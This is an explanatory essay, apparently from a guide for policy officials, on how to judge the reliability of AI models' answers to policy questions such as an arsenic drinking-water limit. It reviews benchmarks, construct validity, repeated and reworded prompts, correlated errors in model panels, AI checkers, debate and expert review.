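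One sample conversation shows that a score can be hard to interpret. The client asked how long unspent benefits stay on a card in Missouri after eligibility ends. Federal rules allow a state to remove benefits either 274 days after it issued them or after 274 days without activity on the account. According to Vals AI's notes for the question, Missouri counts from the date of issue. The model explained both options, said it could not find out which one Missouri used, and advised the client to plan for the stricter one. The grader passed the answer on three of five criteria. The answer was incomplete, but someone who followed its advice would not have lost any money.

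### How the reference answer shapes the score

The question in the Missouri example has a factual answer. Other benchmarks use reference answers that are more open to dispute, or they measure something other than whether an answer is sound.

*PolicyLLM* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced PolicyBench, a set of about 21,000 questions on Chinese and American government policies. Some questions test recall, such as when a nuclear cooperation agreement took effect. Others test understanding of a policy's aims and institutions, or the ability to apply a policy to a case. Eleven models from 2024 and 2025 averaged between 58% and 66%. They generally did worst on recall and best on application, which Bao and colleagues attribute to general training in reasoning rather than mastery of policy. If so, an agency would do better to give a model the text of the Safe Drinking Water Act than to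 rely on the model's memory of it.

One of the sample questions describes a $2 million Federal Emergency Management Agency project with an 80% federal share and a 1.91% cost increase, and asks how much the local government pays. The reference answer is $7,640, which is one fifth of the increase alone. It is at least as natural to read the question as asking for one fifth of the whole project, including the increase, but a model that answered $407,640 would get no credit. Four outside experts checked 120 PolicyBench questions and judged 96.1% of the reference answers correct, which is good for a test of this size but leaves about one in 25 in doubt.

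Language models helped to write much of PolicyBench, including the wrong options in its multiple-choice questions. To see whether the choice of writer mattered, Bao and colleagues compared scores on questions by GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen-3 with scores on a mixture from all three. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model tested | Mixture | GPT-4o's questions | Claude 4 Sonnet's questions | Qwen-3's questions |
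|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 84 | 49 | 69 | 89 |
| GPT-4o | 75 | 82 | 71 | 85 |
| Qwen-3 | 89 | 88 | 86 | 92 |
| Llama-4 | 82 | 88 | 84 | 89 |

Claude 4 Sonnet came second of seven models on questions from a mixture of writers and last on GPT-4o's questions. GPT-4o and Qwen-3 did better on questions they had written than on the mixture, but Claude 4 Sonnet did much worse on its own questions, so models do not simply score higher on questions in their own style. Bao and colleagues recommend using several writers so that their quirks average out. That is sensible but may not remove the problem entirely. Llama-4 scored lower on the mixture than on any single writer's questions.

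In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six models the contents of 15 proposed Romanian laws and asked for the most likely official justification of each. Another language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for closeness to the reference answer, the law's real explanatory memorandum. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 all averaged above 4.6. Three versions of Llama, which anyone can download, averaged between 3.75 and 4.0.

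The models did best on procedural amendments and on laws that put European Union directives into effect, where justifications follow a familiar pattern. They did worst on proposals with particular political origins, such as one that set aside money for a specific religious institution, and tended to give plausible reasons for these that had no basis in the case. Claude Haiku 4.5 often identified the right kinds of argument but got dates wrong or invented article numbers, errors that a busy legislator could easily miss.

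The grading has weaknesses too. The judge never gave a score below 3, and it tended to give longer answers higher scores. The top three models wrote roughly twice as much as the others, so some of their lead may be due to length.

Even a perfect judge would measure only agreement with the official reasons. A bad law can have a well-written memorandum, and the reasons in the memorandum may not be the ones that persuaded the law's sponsors. EPA, for example, gave official reasons for its proposed arsenic limit of 5 micrograms and later for its final limit of 10. A model that reproduced either set of reasons would score well against the corresponding document, but those scores wouldn't help an official choose between 5 and 10.

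*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* tested answers to questions about residential tenancy law in New South Wales. Two legal experts examined the responses to 300 questions. They checked each answer against the reference answer, and also whether the cited evidence applied and supported what the model had said. They then judged whether the model should have answered at all, or should have asked for more facts, declined or referred the person elsewhere. They counted a response as trustworthy only if it passed every applicable check and contained no serious error, such as an invented citation or an unsupported deadline.

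Without safeguards, the system's answers were 82.3% accurate, but only 58.7% of its responses were trustworthy. At least 23.6% of responses therefore had the right answer but were not trustworthy. The researchers then added safeguards one at a time, including a filter for material from the wrong jurisdiction and a check of each claim against its source. Accuracy rose only to 84.0%, but the share of trustworthy responses rose to 82.3%. Two of the intermediate systems were both 83.7% accurate, but 72.0% of one system's responses were trustworthy, compared with 78.0% of the other's. An agency that compared them only by accuracy would have missed this difference. The experiment used one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, so stronger models may perform better without safeguards.

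### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

Psychologists have long faced a similar difficulty in testing intelligence and personality, which nobody can observe directly. They ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability or trait it is meant to measure. For a test of "policy understanding", the question is whether the models that score well are the ones that understand policy.

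In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well language model benchmarks meet this standard. Twenty-nine specialists reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, most of them recent and none later than 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results, and 53% offered any evidence of construct validity. Reviewers who examined the same papers agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

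Bean and colleagues use the AIME mathematics competition as an example of how a test can mislead. AIME does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's AIME score therefore gives little indication of how it will handle the large, awkward numbers common in an agency's cost estimates.

Training can also raise a score without improving the ability that the test is supposed to measure. Bao and colleagues trained a small model on 80% of PolicyBench and tested it on the rest, keeping all questions about any one document on the same side of the split. Its score for recalling facts about American policies rose from 23% to 35%, while its score for understanding those policies rose by less than half a point. The model had not trained on the test documents, so it can hardly have learned most of the facts in them. It had probably become better at the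 style of the recall questions.

One way to check what a test measures is to see how its scores relate to scores on other tests. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should predict these relationships before writing the test. For a test of reasoning, for instance, they should set out how reasoning relates to narrower tasks and to other abilities such as memory, and then check whether scores follow the predicted pattern. Bao and colleagues made a similar check after the fact and found that PolicyBench scores had a correlation of −0.69 with scores on a general reasoning test and about zero with scores on a legal one. They concluded that understanding policy is a separate ability. The result is weak evidence because they compared only four models. With four, a correlation at least as strong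 as −0.69 would arise by chance about 31% of the time.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that a standard statistical method for inferring underlying abilities from many test scores often measures model size instead. If larger models do better on almost everything, a high score on a policy test may reflect size more than particular skill with policy.

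Officials need a simpler procedure than this, and *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief for Stanford University, offers one. It has three steps: establish exactly what someone is claiming about a model, find out what they tested, and decide whether the two match. The brief demonstrates the procedure on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with doctorates get only 65% of them right.

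Suppose a model does very well on GPQA. Salaudeen and colleagues consider three claims that a developer might then make:

- The model can accurately answer specialised multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. The score mostly supports this, because the claim closely matches the test.
- The model can answer specialised questions in scientific fields generally. This needs more evidence, including questions from fields such as medicine and engineering and questions without a list of options.
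- The model has a general ability to reason. The score largely fails to support this, because GPQA does not cover enough kinds of reasoning and nobody has shown that success on it carries over to problems outside science.

The test and the score are the same in all three cases. What changes is how far the claim goes beyond them.

### Applying the check to an arsenic limit

The official claims that "this model can set an arsenic limit". Only EPA has the authority to do that, so a more reasonable claim is that the model can recommend a limit that EPA could defend. This ability is still abstract, and no one can measure it directly as they can accuracy in arithmetic, so the official has to list what it consists of. The official can take that list from the parts of the arsenic answer.

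| What the model has to do | Closest existing test | What a high score would support |
|---|---|---|
| State what the statute requires | PolicyBench; the lease study | Fairly good evidence, if the test covers American federal law and recent amendments |
| Report what the scientific reviews found | RAND's benchmark | Good evidence for reports of a similar kind |
| Calculate benefits and costs from given figures | PolicyBench's numerical questions | Good evidence about the arithmetic, but none about the figures |
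| Estimate cancer risk at low doses | GPQA, distantly | Some evidence of scientific knowledge, but little about choosing between curves that fit the data equally well |
| Decide whether the benefits justify the cost | None | Nothing |

The match is best for the most routine work and worst for the dose-response relation and the weighing of benefits against costs, where the experts and the agencies disagreed. Scientists could write more test questions about dose-response curves, but they do not know which curve is right for arsenic. They could use EPA's own decision as the reference answer for the final judgment, but this would have the same problem as the Romanian study.

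A model that does well on every part of a question may still do badly on the whole. If it gets each of five parts right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right only 59% of the time. Combining the parts is also a separate skill, and the SNAP specialists found that models did worse when they had to combine several rules. Testing the parts is therefore much better for identifying models that are likely to fail on the whole question than for showing that a model will succeed.

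Better models alone will not close this gap. A future model that scored 100% on every test in the table would remove most of the worry about misread reports and faulty arithmetic, but it would leave the last two rows almost unchanged. The gap exists partly because of how researchers score tests. Bean and colleagues found that 81% of the benchmarks they reviewed relied at least partly on exact matching, in which a program compares the model's answer with the reference answer. This method is easy to run and consistent, but it works only for questions with one agreed answer. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that PolicyBench has few open-ended questions, although real policy analysis involves ambiguity and conflicting values.

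### What an agency can use benchmarks for

Benchmarks are most useful for ruling models out. If a model misjudges half the claims people make about policy reports, an agency should not let it summarise the National Research Council's findings without a person checking every statement. A low score on a basic skill can be enough to reject a model, because the arsenic answer requires that skill. The agency should still read a sample of the questions the model got wrong, in case the test is at fault. Claude 4 Sonnet's 49% on GPT-4o's questions, for example, would have been a poor reason to reject it.

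Staff can also use benchmarks to decide which parts of an answer most need checking. Vals AI found that strong and weak models tended to struggle at the same stages of the benefits process, though weak models failed by wider margins. If that holds for other kinds of policy, an agency can use tests of several models to decide what to check, even if nobody has tested the one it uses. The results so far suggest checking local data, recent legal changes and any step that combines several rules. They also suggest opening each cited source, since the lease study found many correct answers with poor support.

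Finally, scores can help an agency choose which models to question further, as long as it ignores small differences. The two best models on version 1.1 of *Public Benefits Bench* scored 76.9% and 74.9%. Each score rests on roughly 1,470 criteria. The margin of error would be about 2 points either way if a model's results on those criteria were independent, and it is probably larger because results on criteria for the same question tend to be correlated. The automated grader's judgments also differed from those of SNAP experts on about a fifth of the criteria that Vals AI used to check it. The order of the top two therefore means little, but the gap between them and the lowest-scoring model, which scored 41.4%, is far too large to be due to sampling error. An agency could reasonably drop the models at the bottom, keep several near the top from different developers, and ask each of them the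 arsenic question.

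## Asking again, asking other models and using AI checkers

Suppose the official asks one of the models still on the shortlist for an arsenic limit, and it answers 10 micrograms. No reference answer exists, but the official can still test this one by asking the same model again, rewording the question, changing details that should make no difference, comparing the answer with the model's answers to related questions, asking other models, or having a model check for mistakes. Unlike benchmarks, these tests concern the arsenic question itself. Most of them can expose a weak answer by revealing disagreement, but answers that agree may still be wrong.

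### Repeating the question

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. A model asked for a limit 20 times might answer 10 twelve times, 5 five times and 20 three times. If only one limit is right, the model is right on about 60% of attempts if that limit is 10, 15% if it is 20, and none if it is 3. The share of the most common answer therefore gives an approximate upper bound on the model's conditional reliability, but no lower bound, since all 20 answers could agree and still be wrong.

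The ceiling matters less for a recommendation than for a fact, because limits of 5 and 10 might both be defensible. A split between them may mean that the choice is close, and the official will learn more by comparing the reasons for each answer than by counting how often each appears.

When the answer is a quantity, the official might average many attempts. If the attempts are independent, the average of *n* of them has

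*expected squared error = bias² + variance / n*

A model's bias is how far its typical answer is from the truth, and its variance measures how widely its answers scatter. Suppose the true risk is 30 extra cancers per 10,000 people, while the model's estimates centre on 10 with a standard deviation of 4. Averaging 100 estimates reduces the typical error only from 20.4 to 20.0, because it reduces the scatter but not the bias. The average would be about a third of the true figure, yet it would look precise, with a margin of error below 1.

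Scatter can also be a serious problem. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could rank people seeking homelessness services in St. Louis by vulnerability. They showed a model the questionnaire answers of two households and asked which should get the more intensive help, then combined tens of thousands of these choices into a ranking. They did this twice with each of two small models. A correlation of 1 between a model's two rankings would mean they were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

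| Group | Households | Llama-3-8B, first run against second | DeepSeek 7B, first run against second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 698 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 561 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

A household's place in the queue would have depended largely on which run the agency used. The models' rankings also barely correlated with those from two scoring systems the city has used (between −0.20 and 0.22). The models were little better at predicting whom caseworkers had helped. Among single adults, the main scoring system ranked someone who received intensive housing support above someone who did not 69% of the time, compared with about 62% for Llama and 52% for DeepSeek. Chance would give 50%. For families and young people, neither the models nor the scores did much better than chance.

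The poor match with scores and caseworkers does not prove that the models were wrong, because researchers have criticised the main scoring system for bias and caseworkers can offer only the housing available at the time. The disagreement between runs does show error, since two very different rankings of the same households cannot both be right. Pokharel and colleagues used small models because they could not send confidential records to an outside company, and larger models may be more consistent.

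The researchers tested larger models on ten pairs of households from public data. Each model mostly made the same choice when asked about the same pair ten times. But when the models saw only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, GPT-3.5 favoured the household at higher risk, while the other seven favoured the one at lower risk. Both policies have defenders. A model can therefore answer consistently because it applies a value judgment that nobody in the agency chose, and repeating the question will not reveal this.

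### Rewording it and changing details

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured models' consistency across repeated attempts and different versions of a question. Its 544 questions are easy for people and come in groups of four, each built around one original question. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeats and variants, and reached 100% when one success in several tries was enough. They were therefore able to answer the questions, but not reliably.

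Some of that drop is inevitable. A model that is right 97% of the time on each independent try will get all four tries right only 89% of the time. The exam also overstates how often models fail easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only original questions that at least one model had got wrong. Questions about visual perception, which matters little for a drinking water standard, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Still, if the best models are this uneven on questions that most people can answer, an official should not rely on a single reply about arsenic.

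The official can make similar variants of the arsenic question that don't affect which limit is right. One version might give concentrations in parts per billion, which for drinking water are practically the same as micrograms per litre. Another might list the candidate limits from 20 down to 3 instead of from 3 up to 20, or mention that the official's director prefers 5. Each version needs several attempts, because the answers would vary a little even if the wording stayed the same. If the model says 10 in 12 of 20 attempts with one wording and 11 of 20 with another, the wording probably makes little difference. If it says 10 in only 3 of 20 attempts with the second wording, the wording matters a great deal.

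However, a model that always answered 10 would pass all these tests, so the official should also change something that ought to affect the answer. For example, the answer should be 3 under the law as it stood before 1996. If the model still answers 10 when asked to apply the old law, it probably memorized the number and produced the reasons afterwards.

### Checking that related answers fit together

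The official can also ask the model for parts of the answer separately, such as the yearly cost of a limit of 10, the yearly cost of a limit of 5, and the extra yearly cost of moving from 10 to 5. The third figure should equal the difference between the first two. A stricter limit should prevent at least as many cancers as a looser one, and the benefit should equal the number of cases avoided multiplied by the value of avoiding each one. A contradiction shows that at least one figure is wrong, but not which one.

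*Validity Without Ground Truth* warns that consistency among figures is only limited evidence that they are right. A model that took all its estimates from EPA's inventory, which was missing some Alaskan water systems, could have produced costs and benefits that agreed with one another but all left out the people those systems serve.

### Asking other models

Ten models that agree seem more convincing than one model that gives the same answer ten times. How much more convincing depends on whether the models tend to make the same mistakes. To measure this, we can score each model 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, then calculate the correlation, *r*, between two models' scores over many questions. *r* is 0 if one model's mistakes don't help predict the other's, and 1 if the two are wrong on exactly the same questions.

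If *m* models have equally variable errors, with variance *v*, and every pair has correlation *r*, the variance of their average error is *v*(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)/*m*. For *n* independent models it would be *v*/*n*. Setting these equal gives the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

*effective votes = m / (1 + (m − 1)r)*

Ten models with a correlation *r* of 0.6 count as 10/6.4, or about 1.6 independent votes. Adding more models hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1/*r*, about 1.7.

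When models share errors, even their unanimous answer can be barely more reliable than one model's answer. Suppose ten models each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent and all ten agree, they are right about 99.98% of the time. Now suppose they all rely on the same source for 60% of the questions, so they are right or wrong together on those, and answer the rest independently. The correlation between any two models' errors is then 0.6, and a unanimous answer is right only about 71% of the time.

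*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. Independent models with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%.

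Agreement was still informative. The average model was right about 68% of the time, but when all nine gave the same answer, they were right 91% of the time. If their errors had been independent, only about one unanimous answer in 5,000 would have been wrong, instead of one in eleven. When the models disagreed, the majority was right only 63% of the time, so disagreement is a good reason to examine a question more closely.

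Some of these shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. Rewording the instructions or reversing the order of the options left the overall figure at about 2.2, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9. Using models from different developers helped only slightly. Correlations were about 0.44 between models from the same developer and averaged 0.39 between models from different developers. The most similar pair was a model from Anthropic and one from Google.

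Larger panels do not solve the problem either. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models were worth 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes on similar tasks. Other definitions, which compare the panel with the full spread of human opinion, gave 2.3 to 6.5. Choosing members carefully helped more than adding them. The researchers started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two with less accurate models that duplicated the others less. This raised one measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56% and the panel's accuracy by up to 1.1 percentage points. An agency could choose a panel in the same way if it had related questions with known answers.

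Models' mistakes also appear to become more alike as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. (This is a rate of agreement, so it cannot be used as *r* in the formula.) More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend using a different measure. An agency that keeps only the top scorers from a benchmark may therefore choose a panel of models that make the same mistakes.

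Arsenic is an extreme case because the models have probably all read that the American limit is 10 parts per billion. For a contaminant that nobody has regulated yet, they would probably still have read the same few toxicology reviews. A panel that knew only EPA's January 2001 analysis might have agreed on its estimate of the cancer risk, which the National Research Council revised upwards later that year. Researchers can measure *r* only on questions whose answers they know, and it may be much higher when the published evidence is misleading.

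### Using a model as a checker

A model can also check an existing answer instead of producing its own. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, built checkers for answers to 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, on subjects from mathematics to mythology. Their main checker has three stages. A model first works out what question the answer would fit and compares it with the real one. It then looks for factual, arithmetical and logical errors, and finally judges whether the answer is accurate and complete. Each stage runs three times, and the answer must pass every time to advance.

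Nie and colleagues tested the checkers on 500 answers to questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a very difficult expert examination, because the correct answers were known. Precision is the share of approved answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the checker approves.

| Checker | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one simple request | 13% | 91% |
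| o3, one simple request | 21% | 78% |
| o3, three stages, each run three times | 31% | 34% |
| o3, three stages, each run five times | 26% | 25% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three stages, both must approve | 40% | 25% |

Even the most precise checker was wrong about most of the answers it approved, mainly because so few answers were right. The published rates imply that only 65 of the 500 answers were right, and that this checker approved 16 of them along with 24 wrong ones. It rejected about 94% of the wrong answers, but there were so many of them that the ones it missed outnumbered the right answers it approved. If half of the answers had been right, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 82%. An official cannot calculate the precision for the arsenic answer without knowing how likely the model was to be right, which is what the official wants to find out.

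Second, these checkers have no setting that makes them gradually stricter. Running each stage five times instead of three lowered both precision and recall, because the extra checks removed a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

Overall accuracy would be a misleading way to judge AI checkers. The most precise checker gave the correct verdict on 85% of answers, but a program that rejected every answer would have scored 87%, because only 13% of the answers were right. The checker was still more useful than that program, because its approval raised the chance that an answer was right to 40%. Its rejection lowered that chance only slightly, to about 11%.

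The checker approved the best model's answers to only 15% of the unsolved questions. People then examined answers to 91 of the 144 questions that had an approved answer, and accepted answers to ten of them. Many of the rejected answers cited works that did not exist, which the checker had not detected. The models were from 2025, and stronger ones should raise precision by producing more right answers.

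Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without a reference answer. The markers gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. For example, a Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%. Nie and colleagues found a similar bias in simple checkers, and their three-stage checker largely removed it. An official should at least avoid having an answer checked by the model that wrote it or by a closely related one.

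Checkers, like advisers, can agree and still be wrong. In Yang and Hou (2026), *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, three models gave identical verdicts on 90.5% of 264 answers to mathematics problems. Yang and Hou treat this as evidence that the marking was stable, but warn that models with shared training data can agree without being correct. The choice of answers to review also affected the results. Automatic marking put two DeepSeek models about 8 percentage points behind three Qwen models. After the three judge models reviewed some of the answers marked wrong, DeepSeek came out about 7 points ahead, partly because the judges had reviewed 70 DeepSeek answers and only 24 from Qwen. An agency that sends only unwelcome answers to a checker could bias its conclusions in the same way.

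A checker's specific objections may be more useful than its verdict, because staff can follow them up. For example, someone can find out in minutes whether a cited study exists or whether two figures add up. A checker that finds no fault in a model's written reasoning may still have missed what produced the answer, because that reasoning is not a full record of how the model reached it.

### Having models argue before a person

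The official could have two copies of a model argue for different limits and then decide which made the better case, instead of asking a model for a verdict. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this method, called debate, in 2018. It works only if a true position is easier to defend than a false one, even when the judge knows less than the debaters.

A model that argues for only one answer can mislead the person judging it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Khan and colleagues in which a single model argued for an answer that was right only half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger models, so their accuracy fell as the models improved. Two pages of persuasive reasons for a limit of 10 could mislead an official in the same way.

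Debate is most likely to work if the judge starts without an opinion and doesn't know which answer the model gave. But the official already knows that the model's answer was 10. Knowing this can cause confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Recchia and colleagues tested 192 people in roughly this position. Each person got four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants answered alone, then questioned an older OpenAI model that they knew was usually right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. The model's own answer was right on three of each person's four questions.

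Participants were right about 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's answer. Those who read both sets of arguments scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The group that read both sets did better on the questions where the model was wrong, which is when an official most needs help. But their stated probabilities were less accurate overall, so the arguments may also have made them doubt correct answers.

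The successes suggest that careful questioning can work. In 72 conversations, participants reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together useful information from several of its replies, or both. In another 20, the model gave the right answer this time, as it might have if someone had just repeated the question.

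In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones, whether or not the model had guided their research. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people and models together had outperformed either alone. They concluded that this was probably partly because people knew things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. People may keep that advantage longer for local facts, such as how many water systems Alaska has.

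These experiments used old models, and the arguments were single statements that neither side could reply to, so a full debate might do better. As a precaution, an official who has already seen the model's answer can give the arguments for 5 and for 10 to a colleague who has not seen it.

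## Expert review

In expert review, people who know the subject examine an answer and its grounds. The colleague who weighs the arguments for 5 and for 10 will be more useful to the official if they know about arsenic. Agencies already rely on expert review for human work, and it can assess parts of an answer that no benchmark covers, such as the choice between two risk curves that fit the data equally well. But experts miss errors and disagree with one another more than an outsider might expect, so their approval requires some interpretation.

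### How specialists have graded model answers

Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, asked 47 specialists in finance, marketing, business and product management to write 413 questions based on cases from their own work in Europe. For each question, the specialist who wrote it supplied a checklist of five to ten things a good answer should do. The checklist for a staffing decision in Germany, for example, might include a step involving the works council.

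Six models answered the questions without web search or other tools. Two specialists graded each answer without knowing which model had written it. They marked it against the checklist, scored it from 1 to 5 on five general qualities such as reasoning and local knowledge, and ranked it against the other answers. An answer counted as solving the question if it met at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 on the general qualities. Grading the six answers to one question took about five hours. For 33 of the questions, the authors also wrote ideal answers, which two other specialists graded blind in the same way.

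| Who answered | Questions solved | General qualities (1 to 5) | Checklist met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts (33 questions) | 92.4% | 4.33 | 94.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.9% | 4.14 | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 3.91 | 58.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 3.78 | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 3.64 | 47.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 3.41 | 42.9% |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 3.04 | 37.8% |

The first column probably overstates the human advantage. The people who wrote the human answers also wrote the checklists, so they knew which points would earn credit. On the general qualities, where that knowledge helped less, they were only slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5. The questions were also harder for models than ordinary business questions, because the authors had to keep rewriting each one until a small model met no more than 60% of its checklist, which took about 30 attempts on average. Still,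 the graders preferred the human answer to all six models' answers 74% of the time, so some of the advantage is probably real. Newer models have not obviously closed the gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

In *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025) took ten papers on Chinese social security policy from a leading Chinese journal, removed the policy recommendations and asked two models to write new ones from the remaining text. Three experts ranked all three sets of recommendations without knowing who or what had written each. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, ranked first on nine papers, and the original recommendations ranked first on the other. GPT-4o ranked last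 on nine.

However, the experts saw only condensed versions of the human recommendations. Models tend to write in bullet points and researchers in paragraphs, so the format would have revealed which recommendations were human. Ke and colleagues therefore had DeepSeek-R1, whose own recommendations were also being judged, condense the human text into bullet points, and people checked that the meaning was preserved. The condensed version lost much of the explanation, which may have been the best part.

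The experts' comments are more useful than their rankings. The experts found DeepSeek-R1's proposals more systematic and specific than the human ones, but also more expensive, riskier and likely to meet more resistance. For a paper on delivery riders, the model's proposals included lower pension contributions for low earners and fines of two to three times any unpaid contributions, with claims that the cost to the state would be controllable and resistance would be low. The experts ranked these proposals first for that paper, so an agency that saw only the ranking would not have known to check the cost and resistance.

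Good writing may explain some of these results. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared research proposals by AI models with recent human papers without knowing which was which. The AI proposals were closest to the human work in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. Arnal and colleagues' graders also gave models their lowest marks for reasoning. A reviewer who judges an answer by how well it reads is therefore likely to rate a model's answer too highly.

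### How far experts agree

Two graders in the EuroExec study often disagreed about the same answers. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.34, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. If there are no ties, two graders would agree on which of two answers was better about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

These disagreements had little effect on the models' ranking because they largely averaged out over 413 questions. Arnal and colleagues estimate that about 100 questions would usually have been enough to separate each model from the next. An official with a single question can't average out the quirks of the one or two reviewers who assess the answer.

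Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tried to find questions on which experts agree. They asked AI safety researchers to score proposals for experiments, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each set of proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, their preferences between proposals agreed only 53% of the time. Afterwards, the preferences they held with strong confidence agreed 68% of the time. The 68% figure compares researchers from different pairs, so the agreement was not simply a result of partners persuading each other. Some disagreements were about how well a technique would work, while others arose because somebody had misread the proposal.

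Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores. They estimated that another researcher would agree with the recorded preference in these pairs 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with it 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the ranking is unreliable. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

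A model that scores low on this test disagrees with experts but may still be right. Running the proposed experiments might show that the model had chosen better than the experts. No experiment can settle the arsenic question in that way, so an official who measures a model by its agreement with experts will count the experts' mistakes as correct.

Experts may also disagree about policy when they accept the same facts. For *What Would an LLM Do?* (2025), Le Coz, Liu and colleagues wrote scenarios in which a charity must choose between four homelessness policies. Two experts from each of three cities ranked the policies in ten scenarios about their own city, and the researchers told them there was no single correct answer. Three experts, one from each city, also ranked the policies in ten general scenarios. The table shows how often two experts had the same first choice, and how often GPT-4.1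 shared an expert's first choice. Random choices would agree 25% of the time.

| Scenarios | Two experts agreed | GPT-4.1 agreed with an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 50% | 50% |
| Johannesburg | 50% | 55% |
| South Bend, Indiana | 20% | 50% |
| General | 33% | 40% |

Each row covers only ten scenarios, so the differences between cities could easily be due to chance. Across the three cities, the experts agreed on 12 of 30 scenarios, or 40%. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about as often as they agreed with one another, or more often. This mainly shows that agreement with one expert is a weak test of expertise, because whichever policy a model recommended, some expert would often prefer another.

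Some of the disagreement between the model and the experts was about values. The experts tended to choose policies that build skills and ties to the community, while GPT-4.1 tended to favor protecting people from immediate physical harm. In one South Bend scenario about people living in their vehicles, the expert preferred grants to help them move into stable rooms, and GPT-4.1 preferred a monitored car park. Better data on how well each policy works would help with this choice, but someone would still have to decide how to weigh immediate safety against later housing.

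The models agreed with one another far more than the experts did. The five largest of the six models made the same first choice in roughly 70% to 80% of the scenarios. An official who consulted only models would have seen near-consensus on questions that divide people who work on homelessness.

When reviewers of the arsenic answer disagree, the official can find out whether they differ about facts or values by asking each which limit they would recommend if the other's risk estimate were correct. Suppose one reviewer recommends 5 and expects that limit to prevent 45 cancers a year, while another recommends 10 and expects a limit of 5 to prevent 14. If both would choose 5 given the higher estimate and 10 given the lower one, they disagree about toxicology, and more evidence could help. If neither would change their recommendation, they disagree about how much to spend to prevent a cancer.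 Congress gave that decision to EPA, so a majority vote among toxicologists can't settle it.

### What an approval is worth

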